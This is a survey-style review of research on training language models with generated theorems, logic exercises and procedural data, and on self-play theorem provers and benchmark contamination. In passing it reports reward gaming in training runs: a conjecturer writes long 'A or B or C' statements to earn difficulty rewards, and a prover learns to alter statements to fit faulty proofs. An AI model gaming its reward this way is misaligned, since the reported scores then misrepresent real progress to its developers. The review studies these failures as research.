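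The model learned to predict the next proof step from the assumptions, the goal and the steps so far. It had 254 million parameters and trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of these proofs, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Between the two stages, the team replaced the parts of the network tied to the logical symbols and kept the rest. One comparison model skipped the first stage and trained only on web text. Two others began with 2.5 billion tokens of simpler data, one with balanced brackets and the other with operations on lists, such as sorting and removing duplicates.

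| First stage | Perplexity on web text | Average accuracy on 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| List operations | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Logical proofs | 11.074 | 87.4% |

All three kinds of symbolic data improved perplexity by about 1% or less, and logical proofs did no better than brackets. But proofs did clearly better on the 17 tasks, which cover string operations, word forms, reading comprehension and combinations of skills. The model that started with proofs also reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model without a first stage, a reduction far larger than the 2.5 billion tokens of proofs used.

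There are two reasons to treat the size of this lead with caution. First, the team had the resources for only one full run per condition, and scores appear to fluctuate during training. The model without a first stage finished at 77.3%, so if it passed 80% earlier, it later fell by more than 2.7 points. Second, the choice of tasks favored symbolic data. Cheng and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of the three models with a symbolic first stage reached 80% on it, so they would have dropped any task that only the baseline learned. This selection can't easily explain the 7.1-point lead over brackets.

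The proofs also seem to have changed how the model stores what it learns. Deleting 40% of each model's weights reduced accuracy by 14.4% of its original value in the model that had started with proofs, and by 24.7% in the model trained only on web text. The experiment supports the idea that generated proofs can help a small model learn language. It leaves open whether they make the model better at mathematics, because none of the tests involved writing a proof.

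### Solver-checked exercises mixed with ordinary text

A developer can also mix symbolic exercises into the main corpus instead of training on them first. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) does this with 28 types of exercise that programs generate and outside solvers check. Several involve first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", or theorems derived with the automated prover E. Others involve planning, grammatical analysis, calculating probabilities or solving equations.

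They trained a model with 56 million parameters from scratch on 500 million tokens of web text. They trained other models on the same text plus exercises equal to 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of its size. They then measured how well the models predicted the correct answers on PlatinumBench, a set of 15 tasks in mathematics, logic, reading tables and similar skills. The exercises improved these predictions and slightly improved predictions of ordinary web text. The 50% mix, in which exercises made up one third of all tokens, worked best. The pattern was similar when they replaced the web text with the SYNTH corpus or used the exercises to fine-tune a pretrained model.

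But the exercises supplemented the ordinary text, so the model with the best mixture trained on 750 million tokens and its baseline on only 500 million. An extra 250 million tokens of web text would probably have helped too, especially for a model trained on so little data. Lacombe and colleagues reply that generated tokens take almost no resources to produce. That is true, but training on them takes as much compute as training on any other tokens. The results also don't separate the effect of the logic exercises from that of the other exercises, so the benefit may come mainly from equations or planning.

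Generating 5 billion tokens took little compute, about three days on 48 processor threads, or roughly 3,500 thread-hours. Alchemy's search for mutated theorems took about 1.7 million core-hours and probably yielded fewer tokens.

In a second paper, *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) removed the difference in training compute. They continued training four pretrained models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on a mixture of web text and instruction data. In the test models, exercises replaced 20% of the tokens, and the number of training updates stayed the same. This is a late stage of training, between continual pretraining and fine-tuning, so the results are limited evidence about training from scratch.

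Four of the new collection's 50 exercise types come from proof assistants. In one, the model picks the only candidate that completes a Lean proof with a missing line. In another, it predicts whether a Lean proof will compile. The other two are based on Metamath. In one of these, the model decides whether a statement follows from others, and in the other it identifies the smallest set of theorems that is enough to prove a statement.

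The team compared this collection with three others: Reasoning Gym and SynLogic, which consist mostly of puzzles and games for reinforcement learning, and Procedural Warmup, a set of very simple symbolic tasks. The table shows average scores over five runs for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Data replacing 20% of tokens | Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | Logic questions (LogiQA) | School science (ARC-Challenge) | Algorithmic puzzles (BBH) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
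|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 | 42.1 |

The gain of 8.6 points on DROP is far larger than the variation between runs. Reasoning Core's other gains are between 0.6 and 1.7 points, and it did no visible harm to general knowledge. Part of the DROP gain may come from format, since DROP's questions have short answers, as do most of the exercises. Sileo and colleagues found that the models could still predict long answers, but a model may also have learned when to give a short one. SynLogic and Procedural Warmup lowered scores on most of the reasoning tests, so replacing a fifth of the data with checkable exercises doesn't guarantee a benefit.

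In their Reasoning Gym results, exercises that the model partly learned carried over best to other tasks. Exercises it hardly learned were generally of little use, and those it mastered completely were no better than the partly learned ones. A corpus of theorems may similarly need a range of difficulty suited to the model, but a developer can't necessarily find that range by testing a much smaller model. When the team ranked exercises by usefulness, two models from the same family agreed on 84% of pairs. Each agreed with a model from another family on only 67% to 69%.

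For grammatical analysis and for finding paths through a graph, the team also tried training on answers that included every step of a correct algorithm. The models did worse than when they trained on the final answer alone, even with equal budgets. Lacombe and colleagues had included such steps in half of the examples where they were available, but didn't test their effect separately. If this finding extended to mathematics, statements with short answers might be better training data than statements with full proofs. That is uncertain, because a proof usually contains ideas that a log of an algorithm's steps doesn't, and Cheng and colleagues got their results by training on proof steps.

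Even data generated entirely by programs proved difficult to check. Sileo and colleagues audited Reasoning Gym with AI models and human reviewers and confirmed serious defects in 13 of its 105 tasks. In one, the scoring program gave full credit to any non-empty answer.

### Brackets, lists and stacks

The data furthest from theorems, called procedural or abstract data, comes from very simple programs and has no mathematical content. Researchers hope that a model will learn general habits from it, such as keeping track of changing information, that make later learning easier. They tried this for mathematics as early as 2021 with a system called LIME.

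Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, found that training first on a tiny amount of such data greatly reduced the amount of ordinary data models needed. They trained small GPT-2-style models on a few million tokens of list operations, then on one of three ordinary corpora. The table shows how much of each corpus these models needed to match a baseline trained on all of it.

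| Ordinary corpus | Full size | Procedural tokens | Share of corpus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 655 million tokens | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Documented code (CodeParrot) | 1 billion tokens | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Informal mathematics (DeepMind-Math) | 1.6 billion tokens | 10.4 million | 86% |

For web text, each procedural token replaced about 140 ordinary ones. Adding procedural data beyond a few million tokens often brought no further gain, so this rate doesn't hold for larger amounts. Mathematics benefited least, needing 14% fewer ordinary tokens with five times as many procedural tokens. Jiang and colleagues also report consistent improvements in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and with up to 10.5 billion tokens of ordinary text.

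A set of smaller experiments tested several simple explanations for why training on procedural sequences helps. Models trained first on these sequences and then on tasks such as addition, sorting and finding an item in a long list. Shuffling the symbols within each sequence removed the benefit, even though the model saw each symbol just as often. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also sharply reduced performance. The benefit therefore depends on the patterns in the data, not only on starting with weights of a better size.

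Results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that these savings shrink as training gets longer. After 100 billion tokens of web text, their model that began with list operations had a perplexity less than 1% better than the baseline's and slightly lower accuracy on the 17 tasks. The experiments differ in that Cheng and colleagues used 2.5 billion tokens of list operations, while Jiang and colleagues found that a few million were enough. Still, a method that saves 45% of a small corpus may save very little of a corpus as large as those developers now use.

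Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, looked for benefits that perplexity doesn't measure. Their data simulates a stack, a pile where a program can add an item to the top or remove the top one. The model sees a sequence of these operations and must list the items left. For example, if the program adds A, adds B, removes the top item and adds C, the stack contains C and A.

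They trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters first on this task and then on 2.7 or 7.2 billion tokens of educational web text. The first stage used about 1% as many tokens as the second. They then fine-tuned the models on questions that need several facts to answer. On MuSiQue, one of three such benchmarks, the smaller model scored up to 3.9 points higher than a baseline that had skipped the stack task. The larger model also improved on MuSiQue and on a second benchmark but hardly changed on the third. These scores are averages over nine fine-tuned models, three from each of three pretraining runs, so they are more reliable than the single-run results of Cheng and colleagues. However, the loss on web text was about the same as the baseline's for the smaller model and slightly worse for the larger one.

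The improvement was limited to questions where each step depends on the one before, such as finding the birthplace of a film's director. Performance on questions that compare two separate facts didn't consistently improve. Steps in a proof also depend on earlier results, but the team didn't test proofs.

The benefit disappeared when the program removed the oldest item instead of the newest, which turns the stack into a queue. Models trained on this version did worse on the question-answering benchmarks than models with no first stage. The input sequences were identical, and only the correct answers differed. The later loss on web text was also similar for the two tasks, so it would have given a developer no reason to prefer one.

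This result makes it hard to draw conclusions about theorems from experiments with abstract data. If replacing a stack with a queue can turn a gain into a loss, then a gain from stacks is weak evidence about Lean theorems, which differ from stacks far more than queues do. The result also makes it risky to generalize from one theorem generator to another, since a model may learn different habits from mutated theorems than from logical proofs, even if both are correct.

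### Early and late use

Shinnick and colleagues also varied when the stack task took place. It helped most at the start and less when they inserted it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through training on web text. When they left it until the end, the average score on the three benchmarks didn't improve. The benefit of doing the task at the start lasted through billions of tokens of web text. Repeating the task three more times during training improved scores on two benchmarks and lowered them on the third.

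The comparison by Sileo and colleagues suggests the same. Procedural Warmup reimplements tasks from the collection that Jiang and colleagues used at the start of training. When it was added late, scores fell on DROP, ARC-Challenge and the algorithmic puzzles, but in the same experiment the broader Reasoning Core collection helped when added late. Very simple data may mainly help a network that hasn't learned anything yet, while richer exercises can still help one that has. Alchemy's theorems are closer to the richer exercises, since they helped models that had already finished pretraining. None of these teams tested theorems both early and late, so the best time to use them is unknown.

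*Front-Loading Reasoning*, by Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, studied when in training to add reasoning data in general. As Shinnick and colleagues summarize it, such data brings benefits in pretraining that fine-tuning doesn't fully reproduce. Alchemy's results don't clearly show this advantage. Fine-tuning on the new proof steps helped DeepSeek-Coder more than continual pretraining on the variants did. But the two stages used different amounts and formats of data, and continual pretraining of a finished model already comes late in its training.

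### What developers disclose

At least one large model has trained on generated logic problems from pretraining onward. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active for any one token, which trained on 25 trillion tokens. One of its new synthetic datasets covers formal logic, including problems on translating between English and logical notation and on using truth tables, which list whether a formula is true for each combination of true and false inputs.

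NVIDIA used the same language model, Qwen3-235B, to write and evaluate the problems and solutions. NVIDIA mentions no outside checker, although a short program could verify every truth table, since a formula with four letters has only 16 combinations of truth values. The dataset is therefore closer to model-written textbooks than to theorems with accepted proofs.

NVIDIA doesn't report what the dataset contributed, and its documentation page, *Stage 0*, lists the dataset's size as "TBD". Nemotron 3 Super beats two models of similar size on most mathematical benchmarks, but it differs from them in design and in nearly all its training data, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the logic problems.

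The company did isolate the effect of two other synthetic datasets, using its smaller Nemotron 3 Nano model. In one test, it repeated the last 100 billion tokens of pretraining with 0.2 billion tokens of generated programming problems added. Scores on three programming benchmarks rose by one to two points. In the other, it trained a nearly finished model on 100 billion more tokens, including 1 billion tokens of generated multiple-choice questions. Scores rose from 77.22 to 77.51 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 78.55 to 79.05 on the hardest problems in MATH. The score on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, rose from 53.3 to 56.7, a difference of one problem.

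These gains are small, and NVIDIA doesn't say how much scores vary between runs. But the method is well suited to testing theorems as training data. The last 100 billion tokens are only 0.4% of a 25-trillion-token run, so a developer with a nearly finished model can test a dataset without pretraining another model. The formal-logic dataset could have been tested the same way.

### The missing experiment

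The direct test would compare a large model pretrained with theorems to one pretrained without them, using the same amount of compute. Each existing study lacks at least one part of this comparison.

| Study | Generated data | From scratch | Equal training cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Lean theorems with proofs | No | No | 8 billion |
| Cheng and colleagues | Short logical proofs | Yes | Nearly | 254 million |
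| Lacombe and colleagues | Logic and other exercises | Yes | No | 56 million |
| Sileo and colleagues | Mixed exercises, a few in Lean | No | Yes | 3 billion |
| Jiang and colleagues | List operations and similar | Yes | Nearly | 1.3 billion |
| Shinnick and colleagues | Stack operations | Yes | Nearly | 360 million |
| NVIDIA | Logic problems | Yes | No comparison | 120 billion |

A well-funded university group could run a late-stage version of the experiment. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion more tokens takes about 4 × 10²¹ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip typically performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the run would take about 3,000 chip-hours, or two days on 64 chips. LeanNavigator's output, Alchemy's variants and the three large libraries that AI agents wrote in 2026 are available and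 total roughly 3 billion tokens, enough for 3% of the run.

Comparing three models would be more informative than comparing two. The first would continue training on its usual mixture, the second would have 3% of that mixture replaced with theorems, and the third would have the same 3% replaced with ordinary source code. If the second and third improved equally, the benefit would come from formal text in general rather than from theorems in particular. Training a smaller set of models from scratch, with the theorems placed at either the start or the end of training, would test whether the timing results for stacks also apply to proofs.

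All the models would then need identical fine-tuning on proof steps before comparing how many theorems each can prove. Otherwise, the model that had seen theorems in pretraining would have an advantage simply from knowing Lean's format. Each model should also be fine-tuned both with and without generated proof steps. In Alchemy, about 60,000 generated steps removed most of the advantage of continual pretraining. If the same happened here, a developer could leave the theorems out of pretraining and use them in fine-tuning instead.

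## Training records of theorem provers that learn from their own output

Theorem provers that train on their own proofs have some of the longest published records of learning from model output. In one experiment, a prover was still solving new problems after 200 rounds. In a similar loop without a proof checker, a model lost nearly all its gains by the fifth round. But developers mostly publish the runs that worked, and few test how the prover would have done without the generated theorems. The records are therefore better evidence that a prover can keep improving for many rounds than of what causes the improvement.

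### Expert iteration and self-play

In expert iteration, a prover repeatedly attempts a fixed set of formal statements and trains on the proofs that Lean accepts. Self-play adds a conjecturer, which writes new statements for the prover to attempt alongside the original ones. The share of attempts that succeed measures how hard each new statement is for the current prover, and the conjecturer is trained on this signal to write more statements of suitable difficulty.

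In both loops the model trains on text that it wrote itself. The mathematics is also close to that of pretraining. Apart from a correction for length, the prover in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* trains to minimize:

```
loss = − average of v(y) × log p(y)
```

Here *y* is a candidate proof, *p*(*y*) is the probability the model assigns to it, and *v*(*y*) is 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise. Rejected proofs contribute nothing, so the formula reduces to the next-token loss of pretraining, applied to the accepted proofs. Some other reinforcement learning methods also make failed attempts less probable.

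The loops are still part of post-training because they start from a finished model and train it on a narrow set of problems the developers chose.

Expert iteration tends to stall because a prover gets no training data from problems it cannot solve and learns little from those it solves easily. In one large run on LeanWorkbook, a collection of mathematical problems translated into Lean, only 1.5% of more than 20,000 processor-days led to a proof or a disproof. Self-play is meant to supply problems of intermediate difficulty.

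### STP and AlphaProof

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained the Self-play Theorem Prover in a loop on its own output. The model generated 51.3 billion tokens during training in Lean, nearly as many as in the whole mathematical corpus used to train Llemma. It proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.1% for the best earlier result, from expert iteration.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conjectures, because the two systems came from different teams. The starting model and the amount of computing may also have affected the results. Automatic translation produces some false statements, so the highest possible score on LeanWorkbook is probably below 100%.

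The model also improved on statements not used in training. With up to 3,200 attempts per problem, the final model solved 65.0% of the miniF2F test problems and 23.9% of those in ProofNet, another benchmark. It solved only 8 of 644 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a difficult competition for university students.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, trained on far more problems, about 100 million formal ones by an early count. Its developers described it in *Nature* in 2025. When AlphaProof faces a particular hard problem, a fixed Gemini model writes variants of it, and the prover trains on them before trying the original again. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, consider this approach resource-intensive, because a variant can join the training data only after Lean has accepted a proof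 of it.

AlphaProof's results are strong evidence that a prover can benefit from a huge supply of machine-translated problems when a checker filters its proofs. Its medal-level score doesn't measure how much the variants added, since the system also had a search procedure and far more computing power than academic projects.

### How a conjecturer degenerates

A conjecturer rewarded only on the prover's success rate can produce statements that are difficult but useless. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* shows this happening in a long training run and tests a remedy.

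A Stanford team collected 3,323 problems that a model had translated into Lean. They first removed problems that existing provers solved easily and many that appeared to be false. In each round, the conjecturer wrote one simpler, related statement for every problem the prover had not yet solved. The prover made eight attempts at each original problem and each new statement. A new statement received no reward if every attempt failed or if it was among the easiest 30% of its batch. Otherwise, its reward was the share of attempts that failed.

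After about 4 million generated outputs, the conjecturer began to write long conclusions of the form "*A* or *B* or *C*". More than 80% of its statements eventually had such alternatives, compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. This probably happened because such a statement is true if any one alternative is true, so it can be provable and still take the prover several attempts, which is the level of difficulty the reward favors. The prover had more solvable statements to train on, but this did not help it solve more of the original problems.

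The remedy was the Guide, a third copy of the starting model. It gives each statement up to five points for relevance to the unsolved problem, up to two for a simple conclusion and one for having no unnecessary assumptions. A very complicated conclusion reduces the total to zero. The conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by the reward for difficulty. With the Guide, the length and form of the statements stayed close to those of the original problems.

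To estimate where each method would level off, the team fitted a curve to the share of original problems solved at least once:

```
share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)
```

*C* is the number of outputs generated so far, and *R*₀ is the share solved at the start. *A* is the level the curve approaches, *M* is the point at which half of the gain has occurred, and *B* controls the steepness.

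The fitted long-run level was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. When the team refitted the main curve to random halves of the data, its long-run level varied by about 1.1%, so the 1.6-point gap could be an artifact of the fitting. The version with the Guide was ahead throughout training, which is more informative, although successive points in one run are not independent.

Having the conjecturer write statements for particular unsolved problems made a larger difference. When the team removed both this link to unsolved problems and the Guide, the conjecturer still produced many difficult statements, but the prover did no better than one trained by reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. Restoring only the link brought most of the improvement. A conjecturer that kept the link but was never trained also helped, though less, because the prover soon mastered the kinds of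 statement it produced. AlphaProof uses a fixed conjecturer like this.

The Guide also depended on human judgment. The team identified flaws in statements from a long test run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize those flaws. The final instructions specifically penalize chains of alternatives. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply a good description of a known fault, but it is weaker evidence that a model can discover new faults by itself.

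Two of the headline comparisons overstate the benefit of self-play. The 7-billion-parameter prover overtook a related model with 671 billion parameters, but the large model had four attempts per problem, while the small one had about 1,600 over 200 rounds. The team also reports that self-play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that reinforcement learning never solved, but self-play took 8 million outputs to do this, and the reinforcement learning run stopped at 4 million. Even a repeat of the same reinforcement learning run would probably have solved a few problems that the first one missed. The two fitted curves give a better comparison, with self-play's long-run level 7% higher.

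Self-play also depends on the prover giving varied answers. When the team trained the prover with CISPO, a common method, the prover began to give nearly the same answer on every attempt at a problem, so it solved most problems either always or never. Almost no statement then had the intermediate difficulty that earns the conjecturer a reward, and the conjecturer stopped learning. Self-play with CISPO did no better than CISPO without generated statements.

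### Repetition that looks like variety

Statements can also become repetitive without becoming long or complicated. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found this in R-Zero, a self-play system that uses ordinary-language mathematics instead of Lean. One copy of a model writes questions, and another answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The question writer gets the most points when half the answers match the most common one, and it loses points for writing similarly worded questions in the same batch.

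R-Zero's average score on seven mathematical benchmarks, with a 4-billion-parameter starting model, rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The share of new questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as a judge, classified as duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. The penalty for similar wording kept shrinking, however, so by that measure the questions were becoming more varied.

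Li and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the penalty. It ignores earlier rounds, so the question writer can repeat questions from those rounds without losing points. It also compares wording rather than solution methods. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about vehicles and their wheels, but both lead to the same pair of equations.

The R-Diverse system has a code-writing model turn each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names. It then compares numerical representations of the programs and penalizes questions that resemble any from earlier rounds. The average score rose in every round and reached 52.6 after five, while the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. Without the memory of earlier rounds, the final score was 49.6, and without the comparison of programs, it was 50.5.

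These results are good evidence that repetition contributed to R-Zero's decline, since both systems accept the most common answer as correct and only R-Zero declined. But each system ran for just five rounds, so R-Diverse might only have delayed a similar decline. GPT-4o still classified more than half of R-Diverse's questions as duplicates.

The most common answer these systems give may be wrong. A proof checker would remove that weakness, but it would not prevent the repetition, which also affects the Self-play Theorem Prover. Onda and colleagues add that this prover's changing mix of training data can make learning unstable.

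### Filters and rewards

A self-play system can use a checker to filter the problems that enter the training data and to judge the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), a different team from MathForm's, varied these two uses separately and found that filtering matters more for stability on at least one of their two tasks.

On that task, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs and tried to predict their output. The filter ran each program twice and kept only those that worked and gave the same output both times. The solver's reward depended either on the true output or on agreement among its 16 answers. The other task used a toy language with 15 operators, in which every program has at most one output. The ranges in the table come from different rewards for the model that wrote the programs.

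| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | – | 14% | 53% |
| True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Off | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Agreement | Off | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Even a reward for agreement led to steady learning with the filter on, but every Python run collapsed with it off. The solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. The solver rewarded for true outputs failed because its training data filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer, so there was no stable answer to learn.

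Pu, Weng and colleagues conclude that stable self-play mainly requires filtering the data rather than improving the reward. In their toy language, however, rewarding true outputs prevented collapse without a filter, although the model didn't improve.

Theorem proving in Lean is closer to the toy language than to Python, because Lean normally gives the same proof the same verdict. A separate filter may therefore matter less for a prover whose reward comes from Lean than the Python results suggest. The warning from those results applies more to systems that translate ordinary mathematics, because a vague problem has no single correct translation. If the reward comes from agreement among models, they can all learn to agree on a wrong translation.

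The team also let the filter admit a fixed share of bad programs, with both rewards based on the model's own answers. A leak of 5% from the start barely changed accuracy on test programs, from 67.4% to 66.8%, but on the training data, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak of 20% but only 0.4% at 40%, so a developer who watched only test scores would have had little warning of the drop.

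The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, the team kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, much lower than when the same leak was present from the beginning. The late change may have disrupted training, or results may vary a lot from run to run.

The system also ran short of useful problems despite a strict filter. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the new programs qualified for the training data, mainly because few were still of suitable difficulty for the solver. Progress slowed once the model was mostly repeating old problems, and stopped after about 440 steps. Admitting some bad programs did not help. The team suggests adding problems from outside instead.

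### Problems matched to the prover's ability

Developers can also adjust the difficulty of problems without training a conjecturer. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), the first Goedel-Prover relied on a large set of translated problems and a sequence of provers, each trained on the proofs its predecessors had found. Goedel-Prover-V2 added scaffolded data synthesis, in which a language model writes simpler or harder variants of existing problems. These variants fill the gap between problems the prover already solves and those it can't solve at all.

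With 32 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 88.1% of the miniF2F test problems, or 90.4% if it can correct its proofs using Lean's error messages. This comparison, the best-known one for the model, measures the benefit of correction during testing, not the effect of the generated training problems.

Leang and colleagues made the simpler problems more specific. They began with 852,641 ordinary-language problems and obtained a Lean proof for 28.1% of them. For many of the failures, a language model used Lean's error message to write an easier problem about the step that had gone wrong. For example, if a proof failed at a step involving the midpoint of a line segment, the new problem might give the endpoints and ask for the midpoint's coordinates. The same prover succeeded on 79.2% of these new problems. The higher rate shows that they were easier,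 but it doesn't show that they were better training data than other easy problems.

This work and a set of harder competition problems produced about 800,000 verified examples. The team then expanded the collection without checking each addition in Lean. A language model rewrote each statement in five ways:

- as a simpler case,
- as a more general claim,
- as a lemma that might help to prove the original,
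- as one step of the proof,
- as a restatement.

The prover wrote one proof of each variant. A simple program kept each variant and its proof if the proof referred to the right statement, whether or not the proof was valid.

Adding verified proofs from reinforcement learning brought the collection to about 2 million examples. Lean accepted 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 240,000 examples contain an error. Many of these may be true theorems with faulty proofs, which would do less harm than false statements.

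The table shows the share of miniF2F test problems solved within 32 attempts. The numbers of problems follow from the percentages.

| Model | Before the expanded collection | After it | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 79.1% | 86.1% | 17 of 244 |
| 32 billion parameters | 84.0% | 89.8% | 14 of 244 |

The gains are large for such a late stage of training, but the unverified theorems may not account for all of them. The starting scores come from models that had only been fine-tuned, while the full procedure includes reinforcement learning before the final stage. Leang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning brought only modest gains, but they don't give a separate score for it. The final collection also includes the verified proofs from that stage.

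The ablation didn't include a model trained only on the variants with valid proofs, so the result for Pythagoras-Prover doesn't establish that checking is unnecessary. Such a model might have done better if the faulty examples taught bad habits, or worse if they taught useful partial arguments. The eigenvalue experiment described earlier suggests that a model can tolerate many slightly wrong answers, and a long proof with one faulty step may be similar.

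The team left out the checks because of the resources they required. But it had already used Lean to filter about 2.5 million candidates for the verified part of the collection, so checking another 2 million seems to have been feasible. The team also noticed that when it checked only the proof and not the accompanying statement, the model learned to change the statement to fit a faulty proof.

With 2,048 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover solved 93.0% of the miniF2F problems and 93 of 672 PutnamBench problems. These were the best results for open models of its type in the comparison Leang and colleagues published in June 2026, but other systems have done better. OProver, which can look up earlier proofs and revise its work using Lean's messages, reaches 93.3% on miniF2F with 32 attempts. Seed-Prover, a closed system from ByteDance, has solved 331 PutnamBench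 problems. Because miniF2F is nearly solved, small differences in scores on it are a poor measure of how much one training method improves on another. Some of those differences may also come from test problems that leaked into training data.

### Stopping points, missing runs and general ability

The length of a run can determine which method looks better. After three rounds, R-Diverse scored only slightly higher than R-Zero, 50.7 to 49.1, but two rounds later the gap was almost 10 points. In the Stanford experiment, the faulty statements became a serious problem only after 4 million outputs, which is where the comparison run with reinforcement learning ended. A developer who stops at the highest score can therefore present a loop as stable when it is about to decline. Reports would be easier to compare if researchers fixed the length of a run in advance or continued well past the peak.

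Most failed runs go unreported. Leang and colleagues mention that training a 4-billion-parameter model on a 32-billion-parameter model's proofs was unstable, as was a method based on pairs of better and worse proofs, but they give no figures for either. Remarks like these suggest that success depends on many choices that published descriptions don't explain, and that the average attempt at self-play does worse than the published ones.

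A training loop may produce an excellent prover that still has trouble following simple instructions. The Stanford team started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning in Lean. The model followed the required format only 51.5% of the time when writing new statements and 54.7% of the time when judging, so the team had to fine-tune it on 2,048 examples before it could serve as the Guide. The team attributes these difficulties to the model's specialized training.

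Training on ordinary-language mathematics can also improve results on broader tests. R-Diverse raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, from 37.4% to 55.2%. But the starting model had received no post-training, so part of the increase may come from learning how to answer questions. R-Zero, whose questions were more repetitive, reached 51.5% on the same test, which suggests that most of the gain did not depend on varied questions. Neither system trained on formal proofs.

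It is also uncertain whether theorems from these loops would help pretrain another model. A self-play conjecturer chooses statements because one particular prover can barely prove them, or because they resemble a problem that prover has not solved. They may be too easy for a stronger model and too hard for a weaker one. The failed attempt to train a small Pythagoras model on a large one's proofs suggests that such data may not transfer well, but a single unexplained failure is weak evidence. A direct test would train separate copies of the same new model on the accepted theorems from the early, middle and late rounds of one run. If the late theorems helped no more than the early ones, the original prover's long improvement would have depended on the loop itself, and its theorems would be much less useful for training other models.

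## Contamination: leaked test problems and machine-written mathematics in public sources

The best provers now differ by only a few problems on miniF2F, so a few leaked test problems can change their ranking. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) searched its Lean model's 33.7-billion-token training corpus for test problems, and found and removed 16 of miniF2F's 244. By comparison, Alchemy's full method gained only six problems on that benchmark.

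Leaks like these distort a model's test scores, whereas corpus contamination affects what the model learns. Researchers have measured benchmark contamination many times, though mostly outside theorem proving. The evidence on corpus contamination is mainly individual incidents and arguments about what might happen.

### How a generated theorem can carry a test problem

Many benchmarks draw on competitions, and translation projects collect competition problems from public forums. A project that doesn't compare its collection with the benchmarks may therefore translate test problems into Lean and use them as seeds for variants. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found reworded versions of 79 of the 5,000 MATH test problems even in MATH's official training set. For example, one test problem is to count the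 three-digit positive integers that are multiples of 11, and a training problem is to count the positive three-digit numbers divisible by 11.

A generator can also reproduce a test problem it has memorized. Yang and colleagues examined CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model wrote, and found rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Memorization may not be the cause, though the effect on the test score is the same either way. One of the exercises, adding up the numbers from 1 to *n*, is so common that a model could produce it without having seen HumanEval.

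Finally, a mutation or deduction can happen to produce a statement equivalent to a test problem. A program that deduces theorems from axioms alone can leak test problems only in this way, because it uses no human-written problems and no trained model. Chance matches are most likely for short, elementary statements, and they become more likely as a collection grows.

### Two statements of one problem

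Suppose a test includes the problem "*n*² + *n* is even", and a generated corpus includes the theorem "2 divides *k*(*k* + 1)". Without their proofs, the two statements look like this in Lean, where the sign ∣ means "divides":

```
theorem test_problem (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n)
theorem generated (k : ℕ) : 2 ∣ k * (k + 1)
```

The statements share almost no text, but they differ only in the letter, the form of the polynomial and the way they express evenness. A model that knows the generated theorem needs just two routine steps to prove the test problem:

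```
theorem bridge (n : ℕ) (h : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1)) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  have e : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [even_iff_two_dvd, e]
  exact h
```

The tactic `ring` checks the algebra, and `even_iff_two_dvd` is Mathlib's theorem that a number is even exactly when 2 divides it.

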